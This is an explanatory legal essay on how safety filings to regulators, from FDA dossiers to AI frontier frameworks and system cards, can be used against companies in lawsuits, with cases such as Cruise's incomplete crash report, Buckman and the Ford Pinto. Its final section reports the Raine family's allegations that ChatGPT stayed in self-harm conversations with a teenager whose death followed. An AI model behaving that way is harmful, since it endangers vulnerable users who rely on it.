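# Legal liability from safety filings to regulators, and whether frontier AI developers should be protected from it

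## Safety filings, liability and three kinds of protection

A safety filing is a document about risk that the law requires a company to give to a regulator or publish. Drug makers submit trial results, airlines report near misses, and *California SB 53* (2025, text in the AGORA database) requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Regulators rely on these filings because a company usually understands its own product better than any outsider does. But someone the product later injures may also use the filing in a lawsuit to show what the company knew and when.

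If writing down a risk makes a lawsuit easier to lose, companies have a reason to investigate, record or disclose less, an effect lawyers call chilling. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects it among frontier AI developers, the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, and finds it especially disturbing there because society depends so heavily on them to discover what their models can do. One possible answer is to shield companies from some of the legal consequences of filing. Several quite different rules could do this, and people who argue about them often use the same words for different rules.

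### What companies file

The most demanding kind of filing is the approval dossier, the evidence a company submits to get permission to sell or operate something. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes extending the approval system to AI, traces the American version to a poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid strep medicine that year after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made firms submit evidence of a new drug's safety before they could sell it, and in 1962 it also required clinical trials for effectiveness. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types in a similar way. The regulator's own technical staff read the dossier, and firms are under the strongest compulsion to file one because they cannot lawfully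 sell the product without approval. Frontier AI in the United States has no settled equivalent. ARI (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on criteria it had not specified, so developers have to guess what a dossier should contain.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the developer sets the objective of keeping the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The developer then argues that the model lacks the capabilities to do such harm, supports this with test results and outside experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour,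 and states the conditions of use under which the argument holds. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe. An internal or external reviewer checks the case, and a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, acts on it.

The nuclear power and aviation industries routinely use safety cases, though whether the law requires one depends on the industry and the country. Buhl and colleagues urged frontier AI developers to start writing them and governments to encourage it. A safety case that a developer writes voluntarily is not strictly a safety filing, but the distinction has limited effect in court because a plaintiff can request voluntary documents too. A safety case would show the plaintiff the company's reasons and assumptions, some of which may have turned out to be wrong.

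An incident report is a notice to an authority that something harmful or nearly harmful has happened. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company therefore often has to report before it understands the cause, and an early guess may look bad later, though the developer can file an amended report. Reports go mainly to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them on to other parts of government. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points out that European aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting.

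The last kind is public from the start, so anyone can read it, including customers, journalists, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk across all its most advanced models. A transparency report is released with a new model and summarises that model's risk assessments. A system card, the long technical document that developers commonly release alongside a model, can serve as a transparency report. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and by ARI's count three states have since enacted statutes on them. In California, the duty to publish a framework applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

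### How a filing meets a lawsuit

Most suits over dangerous products are tort claims, meaning claims for harm caused by someone's wrongful conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes the main types. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting carelessly, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the company could reasonably have anticipated. In a product liability claim, they must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. If the conduct was particularly egregious, a court may add punitive damages, whose sole purpose is to punish.

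A filed warning can matter at several of these steps. It may help show that the company could foresee the injury, that continuing was careless, or even that continuing was bad enough to deserve punishment.

None of this depends on a special AI law. According to a Lawfare article on frontier developers, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and developers who breach it already face considerable exposure to liability for physical harm and property damage. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best main basis for such claims. Product liability fits some of them awkwardly because it presupposes a sale, and a model might cause damage while its developer is using it only internally.

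Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Privilege is a rule that lets a party withhold certain documents or communications, such as confidential advice between a lawyer and a client. Discovery helps only people who have already sued. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, notes that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to find proof, or even to recognise that an AI system was responsible. A published filing may make it possible for them to sue.

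Once a lawyer has the filing, it is usually not hard to get it before a jury. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. According to an evidence guide from Indiana University, statements by the opposing party fall outside the hearsay rule, including statements attributable to a company through the people who act for it. An injured person can therefore introduce the company's filing, but the company cannot use the same exclusion to introduce a filing that makes it look good.

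### One faulty valve under three rules

Suppose a firm that makes pressure valves discovers in March that some of them stick. It reports the fault to its regulator, as the law requires, and keeps selling them. In September a valve bursts and injures a worker. If no rule protects the report, the worker's lawyer may find it in a public file or obtain the firm's copy in discovery, and use it to argue to the jury that the firm had known about the fault for six months.

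Legislators could protect the firm in three ways. A confidentiality rule keeps the filing from the public but not necessarily from a court. A use bar stops anyone from using the filing as evidence against the firm, but they can still prove the underlying facts by other means. Immunity protects the firm from liability for the injury itself.

| Rule | What the worker can learn | What the worker can prove | What the worker can recover |
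|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule | Nothing from the regulator's files, but the firm's own copy once the suit reaches discovery | That the firm knew, with the report as evidence | Full damages |
| Use bar | What the report contains, unless a separate rule keeps it secret | That the firm knew, but only from other evidence such as test records, emails or an engineer's testimony | Full damages, if the other evidence is good enough |
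| Immunity | As much as with no protection | As much as with no protection | Nothing from the firm, for any harm the immunity covers |

The confidentiality rule can keep a lawsuit from being filed, though it looks the weakest of the three because it has no effect at trial. A worker who has never heard of the March report may blame the burst on bad luck and never call a lawyer. SB 53 has a rule of this type, which exempts incident reports from California's public-records law.

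How much a use bar harms the worker's case depends on what other records exist. If the firm tested its valves properly and kept the results, the worker's lawyer can reconstruct what happened without the report. If the report was the only written record of the fault, the bar may decide the case. Privilege would be harsher on the worker in one respect, because the firm could refuse to hand over the report even in discovery. The lawyer then couldn't use it as evidence or as a guide to which test records to demand and which engineers to question.

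Immunity covers the firm's conduct, unlike the other rules, which cover a document. Under a broad enough immunity, the firm would owe no damages for selling the valves for six months after it found the fault, however clear the proof.

### Four meanings of "safe harbour"

People debating AI policy use the term "safe harbour" for all these protections and others. The term covers any rule that protects those who meet stated conditions, so it does not specify what they are protected from. People use it in at least four senses.

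Deemed compliance is the mildest of the three protections. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer that declares it will follow them counts as meeting the state's reporting duty. This spares the developer from reporting under two sets of rules, but it doesn't protect against claims by injured people. A developer that makes the declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard also violates state law.

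"Safe harbour" can also mean an exception for honest mistakes. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, has a similar exception. Neither the deemed-compliance clause nor the good-faith clause of the California law contains the words "safe harbour", although both fit the definition. The good-faith exception concerns the accuracy of what a company wrote, so it would not help the valve firm, whose report was accurate.

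People also use the phrase for protection of the report, or of the act of sharing it. NTIA raised the possibility of safe harbours for companies that disclose adverse incidents, and for companies that share safety information with one another. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a federal draft that would extend existing arrangements for sharing cybersecurity information, which include liability protections meant to encourage companies to take part. The terms of such protections vary a good deal. The version that matters most for safety filings is a use bar. Under a use bar, the valve firm could report the fault without having the report used against it at trial, but it would still have to pay for the injury if the worker proved the case some other way.

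The fourth meaning is immunity from liability for the harm. The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress, has a clause headed "Safe Harbor Eligibility". It would free AI developers from civil liability for certain errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product in serving a client. To qualify, a developer must publish a description of the model's testing and limitations and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and must tell professionals about its known failures. The protection does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort liability for customers' misuse of their models if the developers opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight.

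Someone could consistently favour the first three of these and oppose the fourth, so knowing that a bill "contains a safe harbour" gives a reader very little idea of whom it protects or from what. The phrase is also used for protecting outside researchers who test AI models in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, but that is a separate question.

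### Three positions on protecting filings

Some people would keep filings usable in court, so that a company has to answer for what it knew. LawAI, a legal research institute, leans this way in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), calling safe harbours from liability risky while both the size of AI's dangers and the effectiveness of the remedies remain uncertain. Others would protect only the report, keeping it out of evidence but leaving the company liable for any harm that an injured person can prove by other means. A third group would release companies that disclose their risks or submit to audits from some liability for the harm itself. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this bargain the carrot and ordinary tort liability the stick.

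## Liability for false, misleading or missing filings

Suppose the valve firm had lied to its regulator in March, saying that every valve passed its tests, but no valve ever burst. No worker would have an injury to sue over, but lying to the government about safety can still be a crime. A firm that fails to file a required report can also owe a penalty, even if no one gets hurt.

### Lying to the government and misleading investors

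The broadest American rule is section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the general federal offence of making false statements. A prosecutor must prove that the matter fell within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government, and that the defendant "knowingly and willfully" hid a material fact by a trick, scheme or device, made a materially false statement, or used a document knowing that it contained one. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law firm Combs Waterkotte explains in *False Statements to the Federal Government* that a fact is material if it could influence an official decision, and that the government need not show that it did.

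Section 1001 is a criminal statute, so an injured person cannot enforce it. It also covers only federal matters, so it would not normally apply to a lie to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 has its own ban on false statements. If California let a developer report under a federal rule instead, as SB 53 allows, the same lie could be a federal crime.

Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives investors a separate remedy for false or misleading statements in documents that companies file under the Act, such as annual reports. Under *15 U.S.C. § 78r* (2023), an investor must show that a statement was false or misleading about a material fact when the company made it. The investor must also have bought or sold a security in reliance on the statement, without knowing it was wrong, at a price the statement affected, and must have lost money as a result. The investor does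 not have to prove that anyone lied, but the person responsible for the statement can avoid liability by proving that they acted in good faith and did not know it was wrong. The investor must sue within one year of discovering the facts and within three years of the claim arising, and the court may order either side to pay the other's legal fees.

The injured valve worker could not use section 18 because the worker had not bought shares in reliance on the filing. The section also does not cover a frontier AI framework that a developer publishes only on its website. If the developer copied a false sentence from the framework into its annual report, investors who relied on that sentence could sue.

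The penalty for a missing filing usually comes from the law that required it. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required named makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Under the rules in force in late 2023, a company had to report within one day and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise states that each day without a required report is a separate violation. The penalty can be far larger when a company hides a known danger. General Motors forfeited $900 million after admitting that it had failed to tell consumers and the regulator about a deadly defect in its cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

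| Rule | What triggers it | State of mind | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | A false statement, a false document or a scheme to conceal, in a federal matter | The prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully | Federal prosecutors |
| Section 18 | A false or misleading statement in a document filed under the Exchange Act | The defendant must prove good faith and lack of knowledge | Investors who relied on the statement and lost money |
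| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A late, missing or incomplete report | None stated for the civil penalty | The federal government |

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its detection system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

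The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but that part did not play because of technical difficulties. Cruise again left out the dragging in the one-day report it filed that afternoon, although NHTSA asked on the form for a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise also omitted it from the ten-day report, and first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

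NHTSA already had the complete video, which showed the dragging, when the first report arrived, because Cruise had sent a copy earlier the same day. Cruise was still liable because it had to give a complete written account and knew that its account was incomplete.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also had to write a plan for improving its crash reports and to update NHTSA every 90 days on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Two months later it admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. The U.S. Department of Justice said it was lenient partly because Cruise had cooperated. The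 company had published the findings of an internal investigation and shared some privileged documents, and the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

By then California had revoked Cruise's permit, and the company paid a further $112,500 to settle state allegations of a cover-up (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). Cruise had also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (ABC News, *NHTSA*). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

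The evidence that a false report destroyed Cruise is weak. IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* reports that General Motors attributed its decision to the time and resources the business would need and to growing competition, and puts GM's spending on Cruise at nearly $10 billion. The three payments came to about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of that sum. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, but the crash would have put the permit at risk even if Cruise had reported it perfectly.

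### Why injured people cannot sue for fraud on the regulator

A person hurt by a product can sue over the injury, but suing over a lie that helped the product get past a regulator is much harder. In the leading case, the manufacturer AcroMed asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1984 and 1985 to clear a bone screw device for spinal surgery, and the agency refused both times. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into two components, renamed them and asked for clearance to sell them for use in the long bones of the arms and legs, which the FDA granted. Surgeons used the screws in spines anyway, as the law allowed, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many patients claimed that the companies had lied about the screws' intended use and that the screws would not have reached the market otherwise.

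In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law overrides (preempts) state-law claims that a company defrauded the FDA. The Court reasoned that a company's dealings with a federal agency are a federal matter, and that Congress had left enforcement of the medical device law to the federal government. The FDA can respond to fraud by seizing devices, seeking civil penalties or pursuing prosecution, and the Court thought state lawsuits would interfere with its freedom to choose among these. It also predicted that the prospect of lawsuits under 50 states' laws would deter some firms from applying for clearance, because their liability would be unpredictable. Other firms would send the FDA "a deluge of information" it did not want, in case a state court later found their disclosures inadequate.

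Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the patients should lose, but for a narrower reason: they could not prove that the truth would have kept the screws off the market, because the FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had left them on sale. If the FDA had itself found fraud and acted to remove the product, Stevens would have let the patients sue. That seems the better rule, because a court that follows the agency's own finding isn't second-guessing the agency. Stevens objected that the majority's approach would leave people injured by a fraud on the regulator without a remedy for it, even where a lawsuit would do the regulator no harm.

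The majority's rule still stands. Courts treat fraud claims about the FDA's premarket review as preempted but usually examine other claims case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Fifth Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, extended preemption to a Texas law that required plaintiffs suing over a drug's warnings to assert that its maker had withheld information from the FDA or misled it. Anyone who suspects fraud may petition the FDA to act. But the device and drug statute gives injured people no private right of action, so they cannot sue under it themselves, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent*.

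*Buckman* depends on a conflict between state lawsuits and a federal system, so it would not by itself bar a suit over a false AI filing made to a state office. The plaintiff would still need a state law that allowed the suit.

### Why some courts allow suits for failure to report

A company that fails to report problems after a product goes on sale may be more exposed to liability than one that lied to get it approved. Jan Hughes suffered second-degree burns in 2006 when hot liquid leaked from a Boston Scientific device for treating heavy uterine bleeding. Federal rules required the company to report serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Boston Scientific had written its own test for which burns to report, and it excluded many second-degree burns that could be treated with a cream.

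In 2008 an FDA official told Boston Scientific to abandon that test and to report a burn whenever it was unclear whether the burn needed medical treatment. Hughes produced evidence that the company had filed 62 reports about the device from 2002 until her injury, and 495 between the change in 2008 and July 2009.

In *Hughes v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2011), the Fifth Circuit let Hughes's claim go ahead. Mississippi law already required manufacturers to warn people of their products' dangers, and Hughes used the missing reports as proof that Boston Scientific had broken that duty. The FDA posts these reports in a public database that doctors and medical journals consult, so when a report is missing, a patient's doctor may not be warned. Boston Scientific pointed out that it had described its test to the FDA for years without objection. The court refused to treat the agency's silence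 as approval, and did not require a formal FDA finding that the company had broken the rules.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2013) for Richard Stengel, whom a Medtronic pain pump had left paraplegic in 2005. At that stage the court assumed the truth of the complaint's allegations that Medtronic had known of the danger before Stengel's injury and had not told the FDA, which discovered this only when it inspected a Medtronic facility in late 2006 and early 2007.

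Stengel's lawyers had little choice but to argue that Medtronic should have warned the FDA. Congress forbids states to impose medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. FDA rules allowed Medtronic to send doctors new warnings but did not require it to, so a claim that it should have warned doctors would have failed. Federal law did require Medtronic to report to the FDA, so a claim that it should have done so added nothing to the federal requirements.

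Judge Watford explained in a separate opinion that this solution created a new difficulty, because Stengel would have to prove that a proper report to the FDA would have reached his doctors in time to prevent the injury. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Faegre Baker Daniels noted in *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process*.

*Stengel* rested on a reading of Arizona law that the Arizona Supreme Court rejected in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018). The court held that a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning doctors and other health-care providers, but that state law does not require it to warn the FDA. The FDA may publish the reports it receives but doesn't have to, and a doctor has to search the database to find them. Without a state duty to report, the plaintiff was in effect trying to enforce a federal rule, which *Buckman* forbids.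 The court described a "narrow gap" for plaintiffs, who must sue over conduct that broke a federal rule but cannot sue only because it broke that rule.

Several courts elsewhere have taken the same view. In 2021, a federal trial court in Massachusetts found no duty under state law to report to the FDA, and the appeals court above it has never decided the point, according to Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for drug and device defense lawyers. In New York, a federal magistrate judge recommended in November 2025 that the court dismiss most of the claims against a maker of cochlear implants (Faegre Drinker, *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers*, 2025). JD Supra's *Medical and Life Sciences*, a survey of 2025 rulings, describes a decision that New York's duty to warn is owed to prescribing physicians, not regulators. A company's liability for failing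 to file a report therefore depends heavily on which state's law applies.

The dispute could spread beyond medicine. According to Reed Smith's *Plaintiffs Go 0-2 with High-Profile Loper Bright Arguments*, the Supreme Court applied its reasoning about approved devices to pesticide labels in *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026), so federal approval of a label blocks states from requiring further warnings. Once approval blocks the more obvious claims, a failure to report may be one of the few grounds left for a lawsuit. The same could happen in AI if Congress created an approval system with a similar preemption clause.

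### Whether penalties for falsehood discourage honest filing

An honest company might still worry that a prosecutor or jury will mistake its error for a lie. *Buckman* gives this worry some support, since the Court thought that fear of lawsuits could keep firms from applying. But the Court was predicting how firms would respond, and it was concerned with private suits under the laws of 50 states. It counted federal penalties for false statements, including section 1001, among the reasons those suits were unnecessary. The other harm it predicted was that firms would file too much rather than too little.

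The Boston Scientific and Cruise cases suggest that enforcement can bring in more information. Boston Scientific's reports rose sharply after the FDA intervened, even though Hughes had sued in March of that year. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. In the settlement, NHTSA released Cruise from civil penalties over every crash report it had filed up to then, which made it cheaper to admit past omissions. But both companies were under direct pressure from a regulator, so neither case shows what a company does when nobody has complained.

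A penalty for knowingly false statements probably deters few honest filings, because an honest filer can avoid it by writing what it believes. The bigger problem is that it gives developers a reason not to test their models. A developer that never tests whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon cannot knowingly lie about the result. Penalties for missing incident reports do not solve this if the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers the incident, as it does under SB 53. A legislature would have to require the testing itself.

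### Good faith and vague wording

Good-faith exceptions vary in who has to prove honesty and in whether honesty is enough. Under section 1001, an honest mistake is not a crime, and the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. Under section 18, the defendant has to prove good faith. Some regulators build the protection into the form. In the FDA clearance process that AcroMed used, for example, applicants certify only that their data are truthful and complete to the best of their knowledge. SB 53's exception covers an honest statement only if it was also reasonable.

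Suppose a developer runs a weak test and sincerely but wrongly reports that its model cannot help with biological weapons. The developer has not committed the section 1001 offence, and if the claim appeared in an annual report, sincerity would be a defence under section 18. Under SB 53, a court could also ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its claim. This standard makes it riskier to avoid testing, but also exposes careful developers to experts who criticise their methods in hindsight.

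A filer no longer acts in good faith if it repeats an error after learning the truth. The version of NHTSA's reporting order that applied to Cruise addressed this by requiring a company that received important new information about a crash to file an update by the fifteenth of the following month. A company that corrects its report promptly also has better evidence that the original mistake was honest.

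A cautious lawyer might advise the valve firm to report that "some units showed variation in performance". That sentence would be hard to prove false and would give a plaintiff little to quote. But if the form requires the firm to state how many valves stuck and under what conditions, the report would be incomplete. Section 18 covers misleading statements as well as false ones, and section 1001 covers schemes to conceal. Vague wording is safest where the legal requirement is itself vague, such as a requirement to describe how a developer generally manages catastrophic risk. The public may learn very little from such a filing, even if it breaks no rule.

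If the question is specific, the firm would do better to write that 14 of 200 valves stuck in tests on 3 March, that it does not know why, and that it is still investigating. Those statements will still accurately describe what it knew in March, even if the cause turns out to be much worse than expected. They would protect the firm well against a charge of lying, but they are also the statements the injured worker's lawyer would most want to show a jury.

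## How filings are used as evidence in later lawsuits

An accurate filing like the valve firm's March report can provide much of the injured worker's proof in the firm's own words, although the filing does not by itself make the firm liable.

### From the firm's files to the jury

If the worker's lawyer does not already have the report, they ask for it in discovery. In federal court, the firm must hand over unprivileged documents that are relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the burden of producing them is proportionate to what is at stake. The request will usually also cover drafts, test data and emails about the report. The firm can ask the judge for a protective order to limit who sees its trade secrets, but the worker's lawyer will normally still see them.

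At trial, the firm cannot keep the report out as hearsay, because the report is its own statement. The firm can still object under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge might exclude a report about a different model of valve, but would almost certainly admit one about the same model written six months before the accident. If the worker's lawyer reads out only the damaging sentence, the firm can insist that the jury also hear any other parts of the report needed for fairness, such as the line saying that the firm did not yet know the cause.

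A plaintiff can most easily use the report to prove that the firm knew about the danger. A firm that wrote in March that its valves stick cannot plausibly tell a jury that nobody could have foreseen a failure. The report does not prove causation, though, since the valve that burst in September may have failed for some other reason.

In many states, a plaintiff who attacks a product's design must also show that a safer design was feasible. The report helps show this if the firm mentioned in it that a stronger spring would have cured the sticking. Under Rule 407, the worker generally cannot use a repair made after the accident to prove negligence or a defect, although the judge may admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the firm disputes that. Many federal courts apply the rule to the repair but not to the firm's analysis of what went wrong, so the jury may see an incident report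 even when the resulting redesign is excluded.

To win punitive damages in California, the worker would also need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally guilty of the conduct, or authorised or approved it. A report signed by a senior executive makes it harder for the firm to blame a junior engineer. But the report shows only what the firm knew in March, and a jury would also want to know what the firm did next. If it stopped selling the valves and warned its customers, the same report would be evidence that it took the problem seriously.

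### The Ford Pinto document

Ford's cost-benefit analysis is the most famous American example of a damaging safety document, but the usual story about it is largely wrong. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. In 1978, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

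Ford had prepared its analysis in 1973 for NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to support its objections to a stricter rule on fuel leaks. Mother Jones (1977) reprinted the figures. Ford estimated that the change would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Making the change to 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 each would have cost $137 million, nearly three times the benefit.

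Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined the document's history in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The document covered cars sold in the United States by all manufacturers, not just the Pinto. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas another car had hit Grimshaw's from behind. The figure of $200,000 per death came from NHTSA and represented the cost of a death to society, not the amount Ford expected to pay in a lawsuit. Mother Jones called the document an "internal memorandum", although the heading the magazine reprinted named the federal rollover test.

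The Grimshaw jury never saw the analysis, because the trial judge kept it out of evidence. The plaintiffs relied on other evidence, including Ford's own crash tests and the low cost of possible fixes. Schwartz did not clear Ford entirely, and thought that a limited core of the Pinto story was still valid after the misconceptions were removed. He also cautioned against treating the appeals court's opinion as a neutral account of the facts, because the court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won at trial.

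The public came to remember the analysis as proof that Ford had chosen to let customers burn because lawsuits were cheaper than repairs. A reference article by Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) still describes a choice between paying for lawsuits and correcting the design.

A use bar would have done little for Ford, since the jury reached its verdict without the filing. A confidentiality rule might have helped more, because the filing hurt Ford through press coverage. The episode gives companies a reason to avoid putting a price on safety in writing, even when the regulator uses such prices itself. One notorious case is not enough to show how many companies do avoid it. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether jurors punish companies for weighing costs against lives.

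### Published commitments as a standard of care

A filing may contain promises as well as facts. In a negligence case, the jury compares the company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, and a published promise gives jurors something specific to compare that conduct with.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary outside standards for AI can already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts ask what practice is reasonable and not merely what is common. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, since a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors also skip a test.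 A plaintiff could cite a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice.

A developer's own commitment may be more useful to a plaintiff than an industry standard. Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to give outsiders two weeks to test every new model, then gives them two days. A person harmed by the model could argue that the developer had considered two weeks necessary and feasible. American courts generally treat a company's violation of its own rule as evidence of carelessness but not conclusive proof, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does.

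The promise would matter more if a statute required the developer to keep it. Under the theory of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as a breach of the duty of care. Plaintiffs relied on this theory in four of eight lawsuits over ChatGPT, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A court might refuse to apply the theory to a law that only the government may enforce.

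Plaintiffs can also allege a negligent undertaking, as *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does. A company that takes on a task to protect others must perform it with reasonable care, even if it had no duty to take the task on. The plaintiff usually must show that the poor performance increased the danger or that somebody relied on the company to do the task. A victim who had never heard of a developer's framework would struggle to show personal reliance on it.

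If broken promises can be used as evidence, a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less, for instance by writing that it "may consider" outside testing. Kierans and colleagues still expect thorough documentation to lower the exposure of responsible developers. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that good governance records can significantly reduce liability. This is plausible for a company whose records show that it found risks and acted on them, but the evidence is professional opinion about another industry, not the outcomes of lawsuits. To put its records before a jury, the company may also have to call the employees who ran the tests as witnesses, or show that the documents are routine business records.

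### What the lawsuits against OpenAI quote

Plaintiffs have already used AI safety documents in this way. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o. His parents sued that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes or cites several documents that OpenAI had published.

| OpenAI document | What the Raines take from it | What they use it to prove |
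|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier AI framework | High-risk systems need extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing and fell short of its own standard |
| GPT-5 System Card | GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm category with single prompts, but 73.5% in longer conversations | OpenAI's original tests missed a danger of ordinary use |
| Behaviour guidelines of 2022 and Model Specs of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should respond | ChatGPT went from refusing self-harm requests to staying in the conversation | A safer design was feasible, and OpenAI knew of the risk and consciously disregarded it |
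| Blog post of August 2025 | Safety training can "degrade" in long conversations | OpenAI knew of the weakness and should have warned users |

The system card is the closest of these to a legally required transparency report. OpenAI published it with a newer model, and the Raines found that it included a harder test, which GPT-4o had partly failed. They infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, but the two scores can't establish that. OpenAI could answer that a careful company ought to develop harder tests. Still, the Raines would not have had the 73.5% figure if OpenAI had left GPT-4o out of the comparison, so another developer's lawyers might advise leaving older models out.

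The Model Spec probably helps the Raines most. Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove that a safer design was feasible, but the Raines can point to a rule that OpenAI itself used from 2022 to 2024. They add that OpenAI continued to require refusals for other content, such as copyrighted material. In a news alert about the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family's side announced that the rule changes moved its theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". This shift matters for punitive damages, which the complaint seeks on the ground that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors.

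OpenAI can cite the same documents in its defense. In the 2024 Model Spec, it instructed ChatGPT to encourage people in distress to seek support and to offer crisis resources. In the 2025 version, it instructed ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI might argue that a flat refusal would have left a person in crisis without help. The Raines reply that OpenAI undercut the safeguards by also instructing ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation".

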